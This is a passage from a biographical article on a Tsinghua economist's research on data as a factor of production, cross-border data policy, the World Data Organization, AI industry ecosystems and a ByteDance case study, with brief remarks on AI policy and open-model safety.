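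The bigger worry is cause and effect. A province that is growing quickly for other reasons will hire more programmers and buy more storage, so growth attributed to data could have come from elsewhere. Smartphones spread across China around 2011, which might explain some of the change after that year.

Zhu Facang, Shi Qiule and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Assets in the System of National Accounts*, also found that data capital grew far faster than GDP. They attribute 54.57% of growth in 2020–2022 to data capital, research and development, and computing and communications equipment together. The figure does not isolate data capital's contribution, and the pandemic distorted the period it covers.

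In 2024 Liu, Zhang, Rong and Zhou published a follow-up, *Analysis on Mechanism of Data as a New Growth Engine for China*, whose results partly went against the theory. If data is non-rival, one province's data should also help its neighbours, but they found that this spillover was very small or even negative, perhaps because provinces rich in data were drawing activity away from the others. Data also contributed much less to growth through innovation than through direct use in production. By contrast, Yang uses provincial estimates for 1999–2018 in *China's Economic Growth* and emphasises that data drives growth both directly and indirectly.

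Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing spillover. China's data market may be underdeveloped, with too little data moving between regions, or data may be less useful away from where it was collected. The difference matters a great deal for tiered authorisation, because better rules on permission could fix an underdeveloped market but couldn't make Shanghai's taxi records useful in Lanzhou. They mostly favour the first explanation and call for a stronger data market, which the government also wanted to build.

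They also found that processing data adds more to growth than collecting, cleaning or storing it does. A local government that wants growth from data might therefore do better to train analysts than to build another data centre.

### Books, borders and big technology companies

Rong brought much of this together in *数据要素论* (roughly, *On Data as a Factor of Production*), which he wrote with Lu Zhipeng in 2022. It covers how the factors of production have changed, how to build data markets, how data crosses borders, and what strategy a great data power should follow. The book won the Liu Shibai Economics Prize and a first prize in Beijing's awards for philosophy and social science. In 2024 he and Zhao Changwen published *数据经济学* (*Data Economics*).

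In his 2022 lecture, Rong said that whoever holds an era's primary factor of production will lead that era. He grouped governments by how they treat data, calling the United States liberal because it opposes rules that keep data inside a country, and Europe and Russia protectionist. He called China's approach "data utilitarianism", which keeps data at home but supports its free flow as far as security allows.

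The labels are a useful start but slightly too simple. European law lets personal data leave for countries with adequate protection, whereas Russia requires companies to store its citizens' data in Russia. American policy has also changed since the lecture, with a 2024 executive order restricting bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China. China's position, as Rong describes it, combines the other two, so its practical effect depends on how officials define security.

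Rong returned to these differences in *Cross-border data transfer: patterns and discrepancies*, a 2025 article with three co-authors in the *Journal of International Business Policy*. The differences are expensive for multinationals, which may have to store the same customer records in several countries and prove to each government that they have followed its rules.

*The Data-based Power of Big-tech Multinational Enterprises*, which Rong, Parente, Kang and three others published in the *Journal of International Business Studies* in 2025, describes the advantage these companies get from data. Because data is non-rival, a company can use what it learns in one country in all its other markets at little extra cost, while a local competitor learns only from its own customers. Rules that keep data within a country weaken that advantage, but they also prevent smaller foreign firms from building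 one.

Foreign governments see Chinese data policy as a source of power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) describes commercial gains as one part of a wider contest with the United States, and says Beijing also uses data to improve intelligence and military capabilities. The commission advises Congress on the risks of dealing with China, so it has reason to look for them. Still, Rong's talk of leading the era makes it hard to present the policy as purely about growth.

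### Advising the government

Rong joined a national think tank at Tsinghua as an associate researcher in 2020 and became a full researcher in 2021. In 2022 he joined a China National Intellectual Property Administration expert group on data intellectual property, which means protection for data similar to patents or copyright. Such protection would suit a company that has cleaned and organised a data set, but wouldn't by itself give anything to the passengers whose data it contains.

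According to Tsinghua University, the only source for these posts, central leaders have also written comments on his policy research. In the Chinese government, such a comment shows that a leader has read a report, and it can include an instruction to officials to act on the report. The university gives no names, dates or subjects, so outsiders cannot check what followed. Some of his advice also went through closed channels. In 2022 he, Du Wei and Liu wrote about data markets for the internal papers series of the journal *Social Sciences in China*.

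### The World Data Organization

According to his Chinese staff page, Rong advocated the World Data Organization (WDO) and helped to bring it about. Xinhua's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026) reports that the WDO adopted a charter and elected a council at its first general meeting, held in Beijing on 30 March 2026. The WDO describes itself as non-governmental and non-profit. The council's first chairman is Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads the Communist Party council at Nanjing University, and the secretary-general is Yang Jie. The WDO has more than 200 members from over 40 countries, including companies, universities and banks, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Member TAN Tieniu Elected as the First Chairman of the Council* (2026).

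The Chinese state was involved. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang read out a message from President Xi Jinping at the opening, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for enhancing global data governance* (2026). In *World Data Organization established to bridge global data divide*, Wang (2026) explained the WDO's plans partly by quoting the head of a research institute under the National Data Administration, the government body that coordinates data policy.

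Yang Jie set out the WDO's first tasks in China Daily's *WDO seeks to safely unlock value of data* (2026). It will collect its members' requests, publish research, compliance guides and recommended standards, and spread methods that have worked in fields such as farming and health care. It appears to have no power to make governments follow its standards.

Rong had suggested something similar four years earlier. In Tsinghua University's 2022 profile, he said that China could build "a world data governance organization to coordinate factor flows". The profile doesn't show that anyone acted on his suggestion, and other people may well have made it too.

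None of these five reports on the founding mentions Rong, which leaves the claim that he helped bring about the WDO without independent support. The omission is only weak evidence against the claim, since journalists at an opening ceremony name the chairman and the vice premier rather than the professors who wrote the background papers.

The best clue is a project that Rong led and completed for the National Data Administration. Tsinghua University lists it with part of the title blanked out, as a study of the positioning of "main ** organisations" and the path to founding them (主要**组织的定位和成立路径研究). The government set up the administration in October 2023, so the work came after Rong's remark and probably before the WDO opened. If the asterisks stand for exactly two characters, they could be 国际 ("international"), which would make the project a study of how major international organisations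 came into being. Such a study would have been useful preparation for founding a new one, but this reading of the title is a guess.

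## Work on artificial intelligence and present posts, from 2023

Much of the value of data comes from software that learns from it, so Rong's work on data led easily to artificial intelligence. In his AI research, he mostly studies how a new technology gets the partners it needs, a question he first asked about ARM. He has also written about AI policy for *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

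### The *People's Daily* article

*People's Daily* printed Rong's article *以人工智能赋能高质量发展* (roughly, *Using AI to Power High-Quality Development*) on its theory page on 13 March 2025. Beijing Institute of Technology (北京理工大学, 2025) then listed the article in its May study guide for all staff and students, as one of three optional readings, all about AI. The required readings were mostly speeches by Xi Jinping and reports of his meetings and visits. The university's Party propaganda department issued the guide, so the listing shows that the article suited the official line, but not what other economists thought of it.

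Rong calls AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes many industries at once, as electricity did. He expects it to make traditional industries more efficient. These industries have long supply chains and employ many people, but they face protectionism abroad and an ageing population and rising land and labour costs at home. Rong recommends applying AI and data together to everything from design and production to purchasing and sales. He also expects AI to help create new industries. His examples include the radar that guides Tianzhou cargo craft to China's space station, and software that could plan routes for delivery drones and air taxis.

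These are reasonable guesses about where AI could help, but the article doesn't estimate how much growth it would add. Its only growth figure is a World Bank forecast of 2.7% a year for the world economy in 2025 and 2026. Rong had been more careful in his work on data, in which he and Liu Taoxiong estimated the stock of data before crediting it with growth. The article also quotes Xi six times, which makes it hard to tell Rong's own views from the official ones.

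Rong wants a shared pool of basic technology (algorithm frameworks, computing power and data) that leading firms in each industry would adapt to their own needs. He also supports open-source AI, in which developers publish their models for others to use and change. This would let small companies get advanced technology cheaply instead of depending on closed systems. He wants common international standards and ethical rules for AI, and lawful, orderly flows of data across borders.

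To make AI safe, Rong calls for ethical rules, a way to hold people accountable, and precautions at every stage from research to use. He treats the security of data and algorithms as the core of AI safety, and lists controllability among the qualities AI needs. He doesn't say who should enforce the rules or what tests a model should pass before release.

The open models he supports also make safety harder in a way the article doesn't discuss. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall it, and other people can strip out its safeguards. Publication also lets outsiders look for faults, so openness and safety can be compatible, but a government would still have to decide whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

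### The AI Plus initiative

In August 2025 the State Council issued a guideline on the AI Plus initiative (人工智能+), the government's programme to spread AI through the economy and society. The government's work report in March had already used the name, promising to continue the programme. The consultancy PwC's guide for companies, *企业AI+驱动高质量发展* (2026), divides the guideline into three goals, six fields and eight capabilities.

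The six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants take-up of new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society. The eight capabilities the government thinks it needs to meet these goals are models, data, computing power, good conditions for applications, open-source development, skilled people, laws and policies, and safety.

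According to Tsinghua University's Chinese page on Rong, he took part in drafting AI Plus policy. That page is the only source for the claim, and it doesn't specify the document or his contribution. The university's English page mentions only that he advises the central government. The State Council doesn't name the people who draft its documents, so the claim would be hard to confirm independently even if it is true.

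The article in *People's Daily* is also little evidence of a link between Rong and the guideline. It shares several ideas with the guideline, including open-source models and the pooling of data and computing power. China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) reports that experts and executives expected the guideline to improve traditional industries and encourage new ones, as Rong had expected AI to do. But many people in China held these ideas by then. The computer scientist Gao Wen had called for open-source models, a national computing network and ethical rules in *People's Daily* seventeen days before Rong's article, and unlike Rong he mentioned AI Plus by name.

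### What an AI industry needs

Rong had set out a fuller list of what AI needs in *“i7算”赋能AI产业生态可持续发展* (Rong, Shi and Lü, 2025), which he submitted with Shi Xinwei and Lü Ruoming in November 2023. They argue that companies were struggling to turn AI into a lasting business because models fitted industries' needs poorly, good AI specialists were scarce, the models had technical limits, and ethical and industry standards were not settled.

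Their answer is the "i7" framework. The "i" stands for "integrate", and the seven things to integrate all have Chinese names that begin with 算, "to compute". The table applies them to an invented case of using AI to inspect welds at a car plant.

| Element | Role in the framework | In the car plant |
|---|---|---|
| Data (算据) | Infrastructure | Photographs of good and bad welds from the plant's cameras |
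| Algorithms (算法) | Infrastructure | An image model from an AI developer |
| Computing power (算力) | Infrastructure | Servers rented from a cloud company |
| Knowledge (算知) | Commercial use | What the welders know about which flaws matter |
| Scenarios (算景) | Commercial use | The inspection station, where a missed flaw is expensive |
| Talent (算者) | Training at several levels | An engineer who understands both welding and the model |
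| Ethics (算理) | Shared norms that hold the partners together | A rule on who answers for a bad weld that the model passed |

In this example the AI developer and the cloud company supply only two of the seven elements, and much of the rest must come from the customer. This helps explain why Rong and his co-authors treat AI as an ecosystem. They want the industry's core firms to build the infrastructure with their main partners, find commercial uses for it, and so attract everyone else, much as ARM did with its chip designs.

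The complaint about technical limits is now out of date, because models have improved greatly since 2023. The poor fit with industry has probably lasted longer, because even a model that writes excellent software lacks information about which flaws a particular car plant can tolerate.

Tsinghua also lists a paper by Rong, Kang Zhengyao and Luo Yining on an ecosystem business model for using large models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, in every industry. The *People's Daily* article describes a similar arrangement, with a shared base and specialised applications, but doesn't cover who would earn what.

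Training a large model to serve as the shared base is expensive, even if its developer gives it away. The developer could recover the cost by selling computing power or custom work to firms that use the model, much as Intel gave away the PCI standard and earned its money from processors. But if several free models are about equally good, none of their developers can charge much, and more of the profit would go to whoever owns something scarce, such as advanced chips or, in the car plant, thousands of photographs of faulty welds.

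### People and machines at work

*Situating artificial intelligence in organization* (Li, Rong and Shi, 2023), a short paper from January 2024 on AI inside a single organisation, responds to Ayenda Kemp's proposal of "situated AI" in the *Academy of Management Review*. Competitors can often buy the same software, so Kemp looks for a company's advantage in how it ties AI to its own experience and systems. In Kemp's account, the company chooses what its AI learns from, tries to influence what its competitors' AI learns from, and keeps adapting its own AI.

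Li and his co-authors start instead from the relationship between people and machines. They describe it by its cohesion, autonomy and equality, and link these to three tasks for the company, which they call anchoring, bounding and calibrating. In an insurance office, for instance, cohesion could mean how closely staff and software work together, autonomy how large a claim the software may settle alone, and equality how much weight each side's judgement carries when they disagree.

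*Situating artificial intelligence in organization* appeared in Rong's own *Journal of Digital Economy*, which accepted it on 6 January 2024, and went online the next day. Equality is the strangest of the paper's ideas, since a company can't discipline a program for a bad decision as it can an employee. The paper is a six-page commentary, so it works better as a list of questions for researchers than as advice to managers.

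### ByteDance and growth in two directions

Rong's most detailed work on AI in a company is *Scaling high and wide* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), about how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, grew in scale and scope at the same time. He wrote it with Wan Feng, Shi Xinwei, his former doctoral student Yang Tianxi and Shahzad Ansari, a professor of strategy at Cambridge.

A firm can grow in scale by selling more of the same thing, or in scope by adding different businesses. It often has to choose, because both use the same resources. When Uber moved into food delivery, for example, it needed the drivers and vehicles that also served its passengers. According to the resource-based view, a common theory in strategy research, a company builds up a valuable resource and then uses it to enter other businesses. Wan and colleagues argue that AI can reverse this order, because each new business brings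 in data that improves the AI for the others.

They studied ByteDance alone, through interviews, observation and archives covering 2019 to 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How TikTok used AI to overcome scale-scope trade-off* (2026) describes the three stages they found:

- **Finding hidden demand:** ByteDance's early news app, Toutiao, used AI to recommend articles to readers who hadn't searched for them.
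- **Spreading the AI:** ByteDance reused its algorithms in other products and shared user data between its services within a country.
- **Reorganising:** when launching more apps brought smaller gains, the company gave its business units their own technical teams, which could deal with problems such as conflicts between advertisers and video makers.

One engineer told the researchers that people who often read urban crime stories on Fanqie Novel, ByteDance's reading app, were more likely to click on news headlines with a similar tone. Adding this information to Toutiao's model made its predictions more accurate, especially for people who rarely used Toutiao.

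This is good evidence that data from one product can help another. It is weaker evidence for Ansari's description of the algorithm as improving "by itself autonomously", because engineers had to notice the connection and build it into the model. Wan and colleagues also say that the data from the different businesses must be structurally related. Novels and news are related in that people read both on their phones, but data from an unrelated business, such as cement production, would presumably teach a news company very little about headlines.

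The journal's reviewers pointed out that Amazon and Netflix also make recommendations. Ansari replied, convincingly, that TikTok learns faster because a user can watch dozens of short videos on different subjects in the time it takes to watch one film. He also said that Amazon may steer customers to a brand of toothpaste, while ByteDance's algorithms make them want toothpaste in the first place. That is a much bigger claim, and the Cambridge article gives no evidence for it.

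The study's account of organisation is harder to test. ByteDance first ran its AI centrally and later moved technical work to the business units, and Wan and colleagues credit both arrangements with helping it grow. A manager who wanted to copy ByteDance would need to know when to switch from one to the other. Like the ARM work, the study covers a single successful company. ByteDance has also funded some of Rong's research.

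An earlier version, *Scaling high and wide*, appeared in the Academy of Management's proceedings in 2025 and presented the case as an example of ecosystem growth. The journal version emphasizes the resource-based view, which is more likely to interest strategy scholars outside ecosystem research.

The Fanqie example also raises a question about consent, which the Cambridge article doesn't mention. Under tiered authorisation, Rong's scheme for data rights, readers could let the app use their history to suggest more novels but not to choose their news. If many people refused the wider use, ByteDance would lose some of the advantage that the study describes.

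### Antitrust, jobs and catastrophic risk

In June 2026 Rong spoke at a forum at Peking University on building a Chinese school of economics for the digital age. Securities Times (证券时报) reports in *AI重构数字经济生态* (2026) that he wanted researchers to look beyond the "platform economy" to big technology companies and the ecosystems around them. He called data the "oil" of the digital age, an odd comparison coming from him, because data, unlike oil, is non-rival. He also said that China and the United States were competing to develop the best practice in the digital economy.

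Rong also said that China should take American and European antitrust practice as a warning, and balance the growth of the market against its regulation. The newspaper doesn't report which mistakes he had in mind. He probably meant excessive regulation, since his study had found that China's platform guidelines discouraged start-ups. But the ByteDance study could also support the view that too little regulation is the danger. If every new business improves a company's AI, a large company already in ten industries would enter another with an advantage that no start-up can match.

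Other speakers were more worried about the companies. Gong Qiang, an economist at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, said that algorithmic recommendations weaken consumers' control over their choices. Li Lingfang of Fudan University said that traditional antitrust rules are hard to apply to mergers driven by data and to collusion between algorithms.

Chen Binkai of the Central University of Finance and Economics told the forum that AI is reshaping the labour market, but the newspaper reports no comments from Rong about jobs. In *People's Daily*, Rong praised traditional industries for creating many jobs and recommended that they use AI to cut costs, but did not discuss whether those jobs would remain.

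In these two texts, Rong himself says nothing about catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of advanced AI or using it to make weapons. The closest he comes is quoting Xi, in *People's Daily*, on risks that are hard to foresee. A newspaper essay about growth and a few sentences from a forum are too little to show what he thinks about jobs or catastrophe.

### Present posts

According to Tsinghua's Chinese page, Rong was a visiting scholar in the manufacturing and management division of Cambridge's engineering department in 2023–2024. He became director of Tsinghua's Institute of Economics in 2024, according to the same page.

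He is also an area editor of the *Journal of International Business Studies*, which has published his work on Central Africa and on big technology companies. He probably started in 2025, since Tsinghua University (清华大学) announced on 3 July that year that the journal had invited him to take up a post. He sits on the Chinese education ministry's committee that guides university teaching in economics and trade. His writing for students includes a 2023 textbook with Zhou Di, *数字经济学* (*Digital Economics*).

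Rong leads two ongoing state-funded projects on data. The National Natural Science Foundation funds a study of how markets allocate data and how this affects the value people get from it. The National Social Science Fund supports a project on how to run and govern the platforms where companies exchange data. Such a platform would be a good place to test tiered authorisation.
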